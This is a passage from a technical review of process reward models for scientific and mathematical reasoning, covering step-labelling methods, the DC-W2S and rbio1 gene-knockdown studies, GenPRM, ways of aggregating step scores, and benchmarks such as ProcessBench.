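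Zhang and colleagues therefore kept a solution only if the rollouts and the judge agreed on where its first error was. This kept about 40% of the 860,000 examples, and a PRM trained on them did about as well on ProcessBench as one trained on all the judge's labels. They then applied the filter to 3 million examples, which left 1.5 million. A small PRM trained on these reached an average F1 of 73.5, compared with 61.2 for the judge when prompted to find errors. The PRM also found the error in 56% of the 521 right-answer solutions.

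The filter works best if the two methods make unrelated mistakes. Suppose each gives the wrong label to 15% of steps. If their errors are independent, they agree on about 75% of steps, and only 3% of those labels are wrong. If they always make the same errors, the filter removes nothing and the error rate stays at 15%. The survey *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (Yang, Fu and colleagues, 2026) warns that feedback becomes more prone to correlated errors as it relies less on independent evidence. For example, a judge and a completer that both lack knowledge of mitochondria in heart muscle can both label a bad cut-off as correct.

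The judge in this comparison was Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, which is now old. In Zhang and colleagues' tests, OpenAI's o1-mini, a model trained to reason at length, already scored 87.9 at finding errors. A current judge could therefore change the ranking, at least in mathematics. Steps that use scientific tools may be harder to judge. Zhao and colleagues report an F1 of 0.53 for GPT-5-Mini on such steps and 0.83 on the others, although the reference labels came from their own automatic procedure.

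### Running the code and the tools

When a step contains code or a database search, software can run it and record what happens. Zhao and colleagues used this as the first stage of labelling for Sci-PRM. They collected questions from seven scientific benchmarks and had models from the Gemini and Doubao families answer them with web searches and Python code. Whenever a model called a tool, the system paused the model, ran the tool and added the output to the text, so that later steps depended on real results.

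The first stage marks a step as wrong if a search query is malformed or returns nothing, or if code raises an error or runs for more than 300 seconds. The second stage samples *K* rollouts from each remaining step and marks the step correct if at least a fraction γ of them reach the known answer. During these rollouts, a language model also judges the choice, call and use of each tool, but the label formula counts only final answers, so it does not show how much the judge's opinion affects the label. The procedure produced 17,818 trajectories with 86,314 labelled steps, or nearly five steps per trajectory on average.

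The 300-second limit is convenient but probably too short for some sound steps. Zhao and colleagues note that scientific tools often take one to five minutes per run. On one set of questions about molecules and proteins, the tools took an average of 283 seconds per query. A correct protein search could fail because a remote server was busy. The second stage has the weaknesses of any rollout method, including lucky guesses when a question offers only a few options.

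Passing the first stage shows only that the tool accepted its inputs and finished in time with some output. In the carrier-risk example, the code that pools every ancestry group runs without errors and returns a sensitivity of 0.95, which is wrong for the group in question. A search can also return five irrelevant papers and still pass.

Consider an example from operations research, the mathematics of allocating scarce resources. Suppose a company may carry out project 3 or project 4 but not both. Let *x₃* and *x₄* each equal 1 if the company carries out that project and 0 if it doesn't. The correct constraint is *x₃* + *x₄* ≤ 1. In an example from *OR-PRM* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), the model instead wrote *x₄* ≤ *x₃*, which permits both projects. Code with that constraint can run and return an optimal plan, but for a different problem from the company's.

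Wang, Zhou and colleagues therefore distinguish correct code, code that runs but is wrong, and code that does not run. They labelled more than 550,000 steps with rollouts and had GPT-4o check each step as well. GPT-4o checked the definitions, then the objective and constraints, then the code and finally the output, stopping at the first error. Like Zhang and colleagues, they kept only the labels on which both methods agreed.

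They also found that the answer key in one existing dataset had serious errors for more than 30% of the problems. Each such error produces many bad labels when rollouts are used, because steps that lead to the true answer are marked wrong and steps that lead to the false one are marked right. Wang, Zhou and colleagues therefore kept only problems whose code ran, whose solution satisfied the stated constraints and whose formulation matched the question in GPT-4o's judgement. GPT-4o also checked the steps, so a misreading of the question could pass both checks.

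### Problems built so that each step can be checked

Someone who writes a problem can record what each stage of a correct solution should produce. In operations research, for example, some researchers write the mathematical model first and then generate a question to fit it. Wang, Zhou and colleagues note that this gives better control over difficulty and correctness than altering existing questions.

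Simulated data can similarly supply step labels in biology. Li and Ho used simulated data for their carrier-risk problem, though they grade only the final quantities. If the simulator sets the test's sensitivity to 0.65 in one ancestry group, that value could also serve as a step label. A program would compare the analyst's estimate with 0.65, allow for sampling error, and mark an estimate of 0.95 as wrong. This check would need no annotator or completer, and the analyst could not pass it by guessing the final answer.

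Most of the work comes at the start, when an expert has to write the simulation and decide which intermediate quantities to check. Grading another thousand attempts then takes little extra work. The checks can reject a valid analysis that never calculates the expected quantity. They may also miss problems that the simulation leaves out, such as mislabelled samples. Yang and colleagues argue more generally that generated tasks help only if they are varied, solvable and faithful to the field they imitate.

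A cheaper way to get step labels is to plant an error in a correct solution, so the error's location is known in advance. According to *Sailing by the Stars* (2025), a survey of reward models, the test set PRMBench contains errors that a language model planted and people then verified. The human check matters because a changed step may still be valid. Planted errors may be easier to spot than the ones models make on their own, so a PRM trained only on them could look better than it is.

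### Doing without labels

Gadetsky and colleagues tried to train a PRM in mathematics without step labels or known answers. They took the probabilities that an ordinary language model gives to a plus or minus sign written after each step, and used their first-error formula to turn these into a score for each possible position of the first error.

Gadetsky and colleagues then scored about 13 solutions together, so that the marks on earlier ones served as examples for later ones, and trained a PRM to propose error positions with a high joint score. Marking every solution as entirely correct, or every first step as wrong, could also score highly, so they added a penalty that applies when more than about three quarters of the predictions fall into these two patterns. Training took about 5.5 hours on eight GPUs, compared with 4.25 hours for the same PRM with human labels.

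With no labelling effort, the resulting PRM averaged an F1 of about 48 on ProcessBench, compared with 37 for the same language model judging each solution separately. But it found the first error in only 34% to 44% of flawed solutions, depending on the problem set, and on the hardest set it accepted fewer than half of the error-free ones. Zhang and colleagues' PRM trained on human labels averaged 56.5, and their filtered one 73.5. These gaps of roughly 8 and 25 points only approximate the performance lost by avoiding labelling effort, since those PRMs started from a smaller model that specialises in mathematics.

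The unsupervised PRM's disadvantage disappears under best-of-8 selection, where it reaches 60.1% accuracy and its counterpart trained on human labels reaches 60.0%. Gadetsky and colleagues argue that a PRM can therefore be useful without locating errors precisely. This is reasonable for choosing among answers, but the test is weak because all nine supervised PRMs in their comparison scored between 60.0% and 60.8%. A scientist who needs to know which part of an analysis to redo would still care about the missed errors.

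The method is also less independent of human work than its name suggests. Gadetsky and colleagues removed the labels from PRM800K but trained on its solutions, most of which Lightman and colleagues had selected using an answer key and a PRM trained on human labels. Nobody has shown that the method would work as well on unselected scientific analyses. The probabilities would then depend on what the language model had already learned about the subject, and any error it had learned about heart tissue would carry over to the PRM.

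## Training on labels no expert has checked: the effects of gene knockdown

Biologists have labelled very few reasoning steps, so a PRM for biology has to learn from labels that no expert has checked. In March 2026, Chan and colleagues, at the biotechnology company Genentech and the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology, published a method called DC-W2S, short for "dual-consensus weak-to-strong". It collects labels from several language models and treats a label as more reliable when the models agree. The researchers hope to train a PRM that is more accurate than the weak labels it learns from.

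### Why the answer is easier to check than the pathway

A *knockdown* reduces the activity of one gene in living cells. Other genes may then become more or less active, which biologists measure by counting the RNA copies of each gene. In *Contextualizing biological perturbation experiments through language*, Wu, Littman and colleagues (2025) turned five datasets of this kind into a set of questions called PerturbQA. The questions cover four human cell lines: K562, RPE1, HepG2 and Jurkat. One task is to predict whether knocking down a given gene changes the activity of another. A second task, which covers only the pairs where there was a change, is to predict its direction.

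The answers come from a statistical test that compares treated with untreated cells. In three of the cell lines, Wu and colleagues counted a gene as changed if its adjusted p-value was below 0.01 and as unchanged if it was above 0.1, and they excluded those in between. For K562, they had two experiments and required their results to agree. For each knockdown, they kept at most 20 changed genes and sampled 100 unchanged ones, so the answer is "yes" for about 14% of the test questions.

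These experiments record only the knockdown and its eventual effect. If knocking down ABCF1 lowers the activity of ARCN1, several chains of events could explain it. To tell them apart, a biologist would need more experiments, such as restoring a suspected intermediate gene to see whether the effect disappears. Existing knowledge rarely identifies the right chain either, since only about 3% of the gene pairs in the test questions have a known physical interaction and only about 20% share even a broad database annotation.

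When the answer is "no", there is usually no pathway to describe. A model that always wrote "I know of no link between these genes, so nothing will change" would be right 86% of the time. Grading against the answer key would therefore accept most of its arguments, even though each is based only on the model not knowing of a link.

Wu and colleagues built SUMMER, a system that gives a language model database summaries of the two genes, along with measured outcomes for related pairs. On the yes-or-no task, it scored between 0.58 and 0.61 in the four cell lines, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Without the measured outcomes, the same model did no better than guessing. Wu and colleagues read 300 of SUMMER's answers and found that getting causation backwards was a common error. If gene C acts on gene B, and gene A is related to C, knocking down B should not affect A, but the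 model predicted that A would change.

### How DC-W2S labels and selects steps

Chan and colleagues had Qwen3-4B, a small language model, write 351,000 attempts at PerturbQA's training questions, with database entries and similar examples in the prompt. The attempts contain over 4.2 million steps, about 12 each.

Six automatic labellers graded every step. Three were the same larger model, Qwen3-32B, prompted with no background information, with database entries, or with database entries and worked examples. The other three each used rollouts from a Qwen3 model of a different size, with eight continuations per step and a pass mark of one half. The majority label became the training label, but Chan and colleagues give no rule for three-to-three ties.

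Rollouts always depend on the known answer, but here the judges did too, because Qwen3-32B was given the answer and had to judge whether each step moved towards it. A judge could therefore mark down a true statement because it led away from that answer. Qwen3-32B was also instructed to watch for steps that contradict the database, which is sensible for known biology but penalises a correct step wherever the database is wrong.

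To estimate how far to trust each label, DC-W2S first calculates an agreement score:

agreement = 1 − variance of the labels.

Suppose four labellers give a step the labels 1, 1, 1 and 0. The mean is 0.75, the variance is 0.75 × 0.25 = 0.1875, and the score, which is one minus the variance, is 0.81. An even split has a variance of 0.25 and scores 0.75. Chan and colleagues call the score "normalized", but it runs only from 0.75 to 1 because their formula doesn't rescale it. With six labellers, the only possible scores are 1, 0.86, 0.78 and 0.75. A cut-off of 0.9 would require a unanimous vote, while a cut-off of 0.8 would allow one dissenter. They don't report the cut-off they used, so it is unclear how much agreement a label needed to count as "reliable".

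The other score, called the neighbourhood score, is the average agreement score of the 20 steps most similar to the one being scored. To find them, a program converts each step into a list of 384 numbers, so that steps with similar wording get similar lists, and finds the 20 nearest. In some versions, the program also discards neighbours that concern dissimilar genes. It measures gene similarity from either protein sequences (using a model called ESM) or images of cells after knockdowns (using CellProfiler).

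The neighbourhood score does not measure whether the neighbours received the same label. For example, "knocking down A raises B" and "knocking down A lowers B" are worded almost identically, so if all six labellers pass the first and fail the second, each still counts as a reliable neighbour of the other. The score identifies topics on which the labellers are confident, which is weaker evidence than it may seem.

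A cut-off on each score divides the steps into four groups, P1 to P4. P1 steps score high on both, P2 steps have high agreement but low-scoring neighbours, P3 steps are the reverse, and P4 steps score low on both. When DC-W2S picks a smaller training set, it adds one attempt at a time, choosing one with many steps from whichever group is furthest below a quarter of the total. This keeps easy, high-agreement steps from crowding out the rest. DC-W2S can also mask a group, so that those steps stay in the PRM's input but their labels don't affect its training.

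### A bound on the PRM's errors

Chan and colleagues also prove an upper limit on how often the PRM misjudges a step. They start from how often the PRM disagrees with the majority labels, then adjust for how often those labels are wrong, how close the wrongly labeled steps are to correctly labeled ones, and how often the PRM's verdict changes between similar steps. Intuitively, a PRM that treats similar steps alike will judge a step correctly despite its wrong label if the steps around it are labeled correctly.

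The proof assumes that the agreement scores give accurate probabilities that a label is right. It also assumes that any large enough set of correctly labelled steps has enough wrongly labelled steps nearby, and that neighbouring steps have the same true label wherever the PRM's verdicts are stable. The PRM must also not disagree with the labels, or change its verdict between neighbouring steps, too often.

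For illustration, suppose the majority label is wrong for 15% of steps, the PRM disagrees with 20% of the labels, and its verdict is unstable around 5% of steps. A constant in the theorem describes how well the neighbourhoods of right labels cover the wrong ones. If it is 1, the PRM misjudges at most 9.3% of steps, which is better than the labels it learned from. If it is 0.5, the limit rises to 23%, which guarantees no improvement at all. (These figures follow the proof, which measures coverage as a share of the wrong labels. The definition in the main text measures it as a share of all steps, which does not fit the proof.)

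Measuring the label error rate or this constant requires some true step labels, and Chan and colleagues have none. The theorem therefore explains how the method could work, but can't show that it did. The assumption about neighbours also looks doubtful, because "raises" and "lowers" can be neighbours.

### What the experiments found

The main test was best-of-8 selection, in which a PRM built from Qwen3-4B chose among eight attempts. Chan and colleagues trained the PRM on three cell lines and held out RPE1 entirely. The F1 score covers only the final answers. For the yes-or-no task, it combines the share of real changes that the model finds with the share of its predicted changes that are real. Answering "yes" to every question would score about 25.

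| How the answer was chosen | RPE1, any change | RPE1, direction | RPE1, average | All four cell lines, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A single attempt | 37.5 | 68.9 | 53.2 | 55.1 |
| Most common of eight answers | 38.9 | 72.3 | 55.6 | 57.8 |
| Qwen3-32B as judge, best of eight | 32.4 | 64.1 | 48.2 | 50.7 |
| PRM trained on PRM800K, best of eight | 45.2 | 69.9 | 57.6 | 58.6 |
| PRM trained on the majority labels, best of eight | 53.1 | 75.0 | 64.0 | 68.5 |

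The gain is large and extends to the held-out cell line. The appendix text gives 68.5 for RPE1, but the appendix table shows 64.0. A PRM trained on labels from only one of the judge prompts averaged 66.9. Fine-tuning the answering model directly on data from all four cell lines gave 60.4.

The result in the last row of the table does not depend on the agreement scores, because that PRM was trained on every majority label. The scores make training more efficient. With 100,000 attempts selected by DC-W2S, the PRM reached about 64.5 on RPE1, compared with 64.0 for all 351,000. That is a useful reduction in training, although the labellers had to grade every step before the selection could begin.

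It is less clear that the PRM learned to grade reasoning. Chan and colleagues did not compare it with an ORM trained on the same attempts without step labels. Several of their results suggest such an ORM might have done about as well. Replacing the 32-billion-parameter judge with one an eighth of its size left the average at 68.6, as one would expect if the labels mostly carry information about the known answer. Ranking attempts by the score of their last step, which contains the answer, also generally worked better than ranking them by the score of their lowest-scoring step.

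On RPE1's yes-or-no questions, a single attempt written without any database information scored 19.7, compared with 37.5 for one written with SUMMER's prompt. When the PRM chose among eight attempts, the scores were 53.2 without database information and 53.1 with SUMMER's prompt. If the PRM were picking out good reasoning, it should have done better with the better-informed attempts. A simpler explanation is that it had learned to predict the answer from the names of the genes.

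The model could reach its score partly by learning which genes respond to almost any knockdown. Wu and colleagues note that stress-response genes react to many different knockdowns, so they score each affected gene separately, which removes the advantage of knowing which genes respond often. A single F1 score over all the questions doesn't remove that advantage. Neither does holding out the RPE1 cell line, because the same genes can respond in the other three cell lines.

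The masking experiments test the agreement scores more directly. The table shows results for PRMs trained on labels from only some groups. The last two columns are for a different task, linking a DNA variant to a disease.

| Labels used | F1, RPE1 | Accuracy, disease task (CellProfiler) | Accuracy, disease task (ESM) |
|---|---|---|---|
| P1 (both scores high) | 63.4 | 82.4% | 79.0% |
| P2 (high agreement only) | 60.6 | 84.5% | 83.1% |
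| P3 (high neighbourhood score only) | 57.5 | 81.7% | 84.1% |
| P4 (both scores low) | 52.4 | 80.3% | 85.2% |
| P1 and P2 | 64.2 | 85.2% | 77.2% |
| P1 and P3 | 64.7 | 82.8% | 84.5% |
| P1 and P4 | 64.2 | 85.5% | 86.2% |

On RPE1, the groups rank as the method predicts, but P1 contained about 62% of the labels in the main masking experiment, so some of its lead may come from having more data. Adding P4, supposedly the least reliable group, to P1 helped about as much as adding P2.

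The ranking does not hold on the disease task. With ESM neighbourhoods it reverses completely, and P4, the group whose labels should have been worst, gave the best single-group PRM. This contradicts Chan and colleagues' statement that P1 is the strongest single group across models and tasks. They also report that the 100,000 selected attempts beat the full set here, 84.5% to 83.4%, and conclude that less data can transfer better. The accuracies are consistent with a test of 290 questions, in which case that difference is only three questions. The gap between P4 and P1 under ESM would be 18 questions, which is harder to attribute to chance.

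### When the labellers are wrong together

No biologist checked any of the 4.2 million step labels or any of the steps that the finished PRM approved. DC-W2S therefore depends on the labellers making mostly unrelated mistakes, as does Zhang and colleagues' filter for mathematics labels.

Suppose each of six labellers mislabels 20% of steps. If their errors are independent, they are unanimous on about 26% of steps, and only about one in 4,000 of those unanimous labels is wrong. Now suppose they share a false belief that makes all six wrong on the same 10% of steps, and their remaining errors are independent. Each still mislabels 20% of steps, but they are now unanimous on 54% of steps, and 18% of the unanimous labels are wrong. The unanimous labels would then be hardly more accurate than a single labeller's.

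The labellers in DC-W2S are probably closer to the second case. All six belong to the Qwen3 family, three are the same model with different prompts, and another is the model that wrote the attempts. Two of the judge prompts included the kind of database entries that model was also given. Using different prompts can catch errors from careless reading, but it can't supply a fact missing from both the training data and the database.

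One of SUMMER's errors shows what a shared mistake might look like. The model grouped the gene TXNIP with genes for mitochondrial energy production because TXNIP is involved in oxidative stress, which is linked to mitochondria. Wu and colleagues explain that TXNIP is unrelated to healthy mitochondrial function and should not respond in the same way. The link sounds reasonable to anyone who has often seen the terms together. If all six labellers accepted it, the step would get an agreement score of 1. Other steps with the same mistake would be worded similarly and also score 1, so the neighbourhood score would be high too, and the error would enter training as a P1 label. SUMMER used a small Llama model, and a larger one might not make this particular mistake.

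If biologists labelled 250 random steps from each of the four groups, they could estimate the accuracy of each group's labels to within about five percentage points. This check would require labelling only 1,000 of the 4.2 million steps, and it would show whether P1 labels are more accurate than P4 labels.

*PertReason* (2026) offers a partial alternative. It pairs each measured outcome with a reference pathway, a chain of events from the knocked-down gene to the affected one, so that a program can compare a model's explanation with that pathway. The reference pathways are synthesised from existing knowledge, so a match would show that an explanation agrees with that knowledge, but not that the pathway operated in the cells measured.

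### rbio1: feedback from a model of the data

In *rbio1*, Istrate, Milletari and colleagues (2025) looked for feedback outside the literature. They trained a small language model, Qwen2.5-3B, on the same yes-or-no questions with rewards from three sources. The first was the experimental result. The second was a *predictive model*, a small neural network trained on knockdown data from three cell lines to predict outcomes in the fourth. If the network's predicted probability of a change is 0.7, an answer of "yes" earns a reward of 0.7. The third was Gene Ontology, a database of gene functions, with rewards for statements about genes that fit the database's entries.

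The experimental and predictive rewards depend only on the answer, so this is outcome supervision and can't detect an invented pathway. But the network learned from measurements rather than text, so its mistakes should have less in common with a language model's, an independence the six Qwen3 labellers lack.

rbio1 reached an F1 of 0.67 when trained with rewards from the predictive model and 0.75 with experimental rewards, while SUMMER reached 0.70. Asking rbio1 to reason step by step raised its scores to 0.71 and 0.79. The version trained on predictions found 81% of the real changes, compared with 63% for SUMMER. But at PerturbQA's class balance, about 43% of that version's predicted changes would be false, compared with 22% for SUMMER. Istrate and colleagues argue that a missed effect is worse than a false alarm, though a laboratory that has to test each prediction may disagree.

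The reward can only be as accurate as the network that produces it. According to Biohub's *Reasoning with cells*, training on such "soft" outcomes risks producing an inaccurate model, and the team checked for this by comparing rbio1 with other language models. That comparison tests rbio1's answers but not its explanations. Models that predict the effects of knockdowns are also still unreliable. Arc Institute's *The 2026 Virtual Cell Challenge*, which announces a competition in this kind of prediction, lists accuracy and biological generalisation among the areas needing improvement.

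Chan and colleagues also used their PRM to choose among rbio1's answers. On RPE1's yes-or-no questions, this raised F1 only from 78.3 to 78.9. Even a perfect choice among the eight attempts would have reached only 79.2, because rbio1 nearly always gave the same answer. On direction, which rbio1's training questions did not cover, F1 rose from 34.9 to 62.3. The PRM was trained on direction questions from the other three cell lines, so this gain, too, could come from having learned which answer is likely.

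## The model that grades steps and how its scores are combined

A PRM usually starts as an ordinary language model. After training, it takes a problem, the earlier steps and the current step as input, and scores the current step between 0 and 1. If the policy uses tools, the input also includes the tool calls and their outputs. The PRM doesn't need later steps, so it can grade an analysis that is still in progress.

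### Learning to score a step

Gadetsky and colleagues use a common design in which a marker is inserted after each step, and a small network turns the language model's internal state at that marker into a probability that the step is correct. The model scores all the steps in a single pass over the trajectory. Other developers train the language model to answer "Yes" or "No" after each step and use the probability of "Yes" as the score.

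Both designs learn from a penalty called *cross-entropy loss*. If *r* is the step's label (1 for correct, 0 for incorrect) and *s* is the PRM's score, then

loss = −[*r* ln *s* + (1 − *r*) ln(1 − *s*)].

Only one of the two terms contributes to the loss for any given step. If the label is "correct", the loss is 0.11 for a score of 0.9, 0.69 for a score of 0.5 and 2.30 for a score of 0.1, so confident mistakes produce the largest losses. Training adjusts the PRM's parameters to lower the average loss over all labelled steps.

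The text often doesn't show whether a step is right. Suppose a PRM cannot distinguish between 100 steps, 70 of which are labeled "correct". Its average loss on these steps is lowest if it gives each one a score of 0.7. The score therefore estimates how often such steps are labeled "correct", so errors in the labels carry over to the score. If an expert would have passed only 50 of the 100, the PRM still learns to score them 0.7. The average also weights every step equally, so misjudging the choice of comparison cells adds no more to the loss than misjudging the line that loads the file.

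### Writing out a check before the verdict

*Generative* PRMs write out a check of each step before giving a verdict. According to *Process Reward Models That Think* (2025), PRMs that only produce a score give little insight into their verdicts and use the same amount of compute on every step, however hard it is.

In *GenPRM*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), a different group from the Sci-PRM team, built a generative PRM that also uses code. For each step, GenPRM writes an analysis and then a short Python program to test the step. A system runs the program and adds its output to the text. GenPRM then answers "Yes" or "No", and the probability of "Yes" is the step's score. GenPRM can also check a step several times and average the scores.

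In one case, a solution replaces cos 86° with sin 2° instead of sin 4°. GenPRM's written analysis accepted this because it treated 86° as 90° − 2°. The program then showed that the two values differ, which led GenPRM to reconsider.

The table gives scores on ProcessBench, Zheng and colleagues' test of how well a model finds the first error. All versions have 7 billion parameters. The first learned from the same labelled steps as the full GenPRM, but without written checks.

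| What the PRM does before its verdict | Checks per step | Average F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | None | 60.0 |
| Writes an analysis and runs code | 1 | 75.2 |
| Writes and runs code only | 8 | 69.6 |
| Writes an analysis only | 8 | 78.8 |
| Writes an analysis and runs code | 8 | 80.5 |

Most of the gain comes from the written analysis. When the full GenPRM wrote its code but didn't run it, the score fell only from 80.5 to 79.9. Running code could matter more in data analysis, where a grader might use it to compare a test's sensitivity between ancestry groups, though it would first have to identify that comparison as one to make.

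GenPRM learned from checks generated by QwQ-32B, a larger reasoning model. The conference version of *GenPRM* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports a score of 83.7 for QwQ-32B and 82.6 for the largest GenPRM with eight checks per step. GenPRM therefore seems to have learned most of the larger model's skill at finding errors, but not to have surpassed it.

Written checks take a lot of computation. GenPRM writes about 2,800 tokens (words or fragments) to check one solution to a problem from MATH, a set of competition problems, and about 4,900 for the longest problem set. Checking eight MATH solutions eight times each would take about 177,000 tokens. In a test on one set of competition problems, Zhao, Liu and colleagues found that sampling more solutions and taking the most common answer worked better when compute was limited, and that GenPRM gave larger gains only when a lot of compute was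 available.

Because scientific tools are slow, Zhao and colleagues designed Sci-PRM to judge tool calls without running them. On the molecule and protein questions, whose tools averaged 283 seconds per query, it took 0.76 seconds and was right 76% of the time. The language model it was built from was right 86% of the time when it could run the code. Ten more points of accuracy may justify a five-minute wait for an analysis that someone will rely on, but running the tools would be far too slow for grading thousands of attempts during training.

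Written checks can also guide the policy's revisions. Zhao, Liu and colleagues had two language models revise their solutions using GenPRM's comments on doubtful steps. After three rounds, average accuracy on four sets of mathematics problems had risen from 45.7% to 51.5%. It reached only 46.1% when the models used their own criticism instead.

### Choosing among several attempts

*Best-of-N selection* keeps the attempt that the PRM scores highest out of *N*. If each attempt independently has a 30% chance of being correct, the chance that at least one of eight is correct is 1 − 0.7⁸ ≈ 94%. The benefit depends on whether the PRM scores a correct attempt highest.

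PRMs fall some way short of this limit. In Gadetsky and colleagues' best-of-8 comparison, every PRM chose a correct attempt for about 60% of the problems, but at least one of the eight attempts was correct for 69.1%. The PRMs therefore failed to choose a correct attempt for roughly one in eight of the problems that had one.

A PRM can also score unfinished attempts, so the system can drop low-scoring beginnings and continue several versions of the better ones. Gadetsky and colleagues found that one such search beat best-of-N selection by 2.8 percentage points with a 1-billion-parameter policy, but did worse with larger policies. Such searches also seem risky for data analysis, where a good attempt can start with a failed first look at a file.

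### Turning step scores into one number

To rank attempts of different lengths, the system has to combine each attempt's step scores into one number. It can take their sum, their mean, their product, the lowest score or the last score. Zhao and colleagues add up the scores and subtract a penalty λ for each of the *T* steps, to discourage needlessly long trajectories:

total = *s₁* + *s₂* + … + *s_T* − λ*T*.

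Suppose trajectory A has four steps that score 0.9, 0.9, 0.2 and 0.9, while trajectory B has three steps that each score 0.8.

| Rule | A | B | Chosen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | 2.9 | 2.4 | A |
| Last score | 0.9 | 0.8 | A |
| Mean | 0.73 | 0.80 | B |
| Lowest score | 0.2 | 0.8 | B |
| Product | 0.15 | 0.51 | B |
| Sum, with a penalty of 0.5 per step | 0.9 | 0.9 | Tie |

If A's third step pooled the wrong control samples, its conclusion is unreliable however good the other three steps are. A still has the higher sum, partly because it has an extra step. B has the higher mean here, but if A had ten steps at 0.9 and one at 0.2, its mean would be 0.84, which is higher than B's.

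A penalty reduces this problem but may not remove it. Under Zhao and colleagues' rule, each step adds its score minus λ to the total. With λ at 0.5, the bad step lowers A's total by 0.3, but one more routine step scoring 0.9 would raise it by 0.4. Printing the first rows of the table could be enough to break the tie in A's favour. Such padding raises the total whenever routine steps score above λ.

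If λ is 1, each step subtracts the estimated probability that it is wrong, so no step can raise the total. The total is −1.1 for A and −0.6 for B, which is the negative of the expected number of wrong steps in each. When all the scores are close to 1, ln *s* is close to *s* − 1, so this ranking is nearly the same as the ranking by product.

Multiplying the step scores is easiest to justify when one wrong step ruins the result. If each score is the probability that a step is right given that all the earlier ones were right, the product is the probability that the whole analysis is right. But the product depends on accurate scores. Forty steps at 0.98 give 0.45, less than the 0.53 for six steps at 0.9. If most of the forty steps were trivial and deserved a score of 1, the product would wrongly rank the longer analysis below the shorter one.

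The lowest step score doesn't fall just because an analysis contains many safe steps, so it is probably the better choice when scores are rough and lengths vary. But it doesn't reflect how many steps are doubtful. Ten steps at 0.8 get the same 0.8 as one, although multiplying their scores gives only an 11% chance that all ten are right. Both the lowest score and the product also lower an attempt's score for an early mistake that the policy later corrected, such as a wrong column name. One remedy would be to multiply only the scores of decision points, if a grader could identify them.

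In mathematics, the rule for combining step scores has made little difference. Gadetsky and colleagues compared the last score with the product of the scores for four policies, and the average results differed by at most one percentage point. Chan and colleagues compared the last score with the lowest. Both comparisons evaluated only final answers, which the last step usually contains, so neither shows which rule is best at rejecting an analysis with a bad step in the middle.

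### How researchers test a PRM

Before ProcessBench, researchers usually tested a PRM by how much it improved best-of-N selection. Zheng and colleagues object that the result depends heavily on which model wrote the solutions and is a poor measure of whether the PRM can assess individual steps.

Testing a PRM on ProcessBench requires a cut-off to turn its step scores into the position of the first error. *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* (2026) takes the first step that scores below 0.5 as the first error and reports no error if every step scores at least 0.5. Under this rule, A's first error is at step 3 and B has none. An attempt with ten steps at 0.8 would also pass, even though its scores imply an 89% chance of an error somewhere.

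If a PRM finds the first error in a share *a* of the flawed solutions and passes a share *b* of the sound ones, its ProcessBench score is

F1 = 2*ab* / (*a* + *b*).

This average is close to the lower figure when the two are far apart. The table shows both figures for the hardest problem set. All the graders except o1-mini and GPT-4o are PRMs.

| Grader | Average F1, four sets | First error found, hardest set | Sound solutions passed, hardest set |
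|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on Wang, Li and colleagues' rollout labels | 28.9 | 4.0% | 95.0% |
| GPT-4o, prompted to find errors | 61.9 | 45.2% | 65.6% |
| Zhang and colleagues' filtered labels, 7 billion parameters | 73.5 | 55.2% | 83.0% |
| Zhang and colleagues' filtered labels, 72 billion parameters | 78.3 | 64.8% | 78.8% |
| GenPRM, 32 billion parameters, eight checks | 82.6 | 76.3% | 84.2% |
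| o1-mini, prompted to find errors | 87.9 | 74.8% | 91.7% |

The best grader in the table is o1-mini, a 2024 model with no special training as a PRM. The main advantage of PRMs that only produce a score may therefore be their low running cost. Progress among these PRMs also looks slow. In a comparison from September 2026, *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* improved by 9.2% on a standard PRM trained in the same setting, but Zhang and colleagues' PRM, from January 2025, still had the best overall result. The paper attributes that result to additional large-scale step supervision.

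ProcessBench also contains fewer disputed cases than real work does. Zheng and colleagues kept a solution only if three of up to five expert annotators gave the same answer, and they discarded about 30% of solutions, mostly for lack of agreement. The first three annotators all agreed on only 48% of even the flawed solutions kept from the hardest set. Scientists may well disagree more often about steps in a data analysis, and a test built this way would leave out the cases they dispute.

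Other tests grade every step separately and calculate a different F1. *Precision* is the share of the steps a PRM marks as correct that are correct, and *recall* is the share of the correct steps that it marks as correct. F1 is their harmonic mean. Suppose 90 of 100 steps are correct and a PRM marks all 100 as correct. Its precision is 90%, its recall is 100% and its F1 is 0.95, although it has found no errors. If the test measured how well it identified wrong steps instead, the PRM's F1 would be 0.

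This F1 also depends on the mix of correct and wrong steps in the test. Zhao and colleagues report an F1 of 0.56 for Sci-PRM on steps with tool calls and 0.83 on the others. Much of this difference may come from the mix in each group rather than from tool calls being harder to judge, because random guessing scored 0.35 and 0.61, a gap almost as large.

### What an average can hide

Average accuracy can be misleading. The PRM in the first row of the ProcessBench table passed 95% of the sound solutions in the hardest set but found only 4% of the errors. If nine out of ten solutions were sound, it would give the right verdict about 86% of the time while missing 24 out of every 25 errors. The F1 score reveals this weakness because it counts accuracy on flawed solutions separately. But it does not distinguish between kinds of error, so a PRM could still catch nearly every arithmetic mistake and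 miss nearly every bad choice of controls.

Suppose an analysis has 59 routine steps and one decision that determines the result. A PRM that judges 99% of the routine steps and 40% of the decisions correctly would judge about 98% of all steps correctly. The routine steps largely determine that figure, as they do the average loss in training.

Best-of-N selection would not make up for the weakness. Suppose six of eight attempts pool controls from all ancestry groups, and the PRM scores that step as highly as a correct one. The ranking then depends on the other steps. If those are equally good in all eight attempts, the chance of picking one of the two sound attempts is 25%, the same as choosing at random. Combining the step scores differently would not help, because the flawed step does not have a low score.

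A random sample of steps would contain too few wrong decisions to test for this well. If one step in 60 is a decision and one decision in ten is wrong, 1,000 random steps contain about 17 decisions, of which about two are wrong. Estimating how often a PRM catches wrong decisions to within ten percentage points takes about 100 wrong decisions, or about 60,000 random steps. It would take much less work to collect wrong decisions on purpose, for example from attempts at simulated problems such as Li and Ho's, where the decision points are already known.

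## Training a language model on step scores

Best-of-N selection leaves the policy unchanged, so each new question requires generating and grading a new batch of attempts. Training on the step scores changes the policy, which may improve its first attempt. It also makes the PRM's errors matter more. Selection can only pick from attempts the policy was already likely to write, whereas training keeps moving the policy towards whatever the PRM scores highly, even when the score is wrong.

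### Group-relative training

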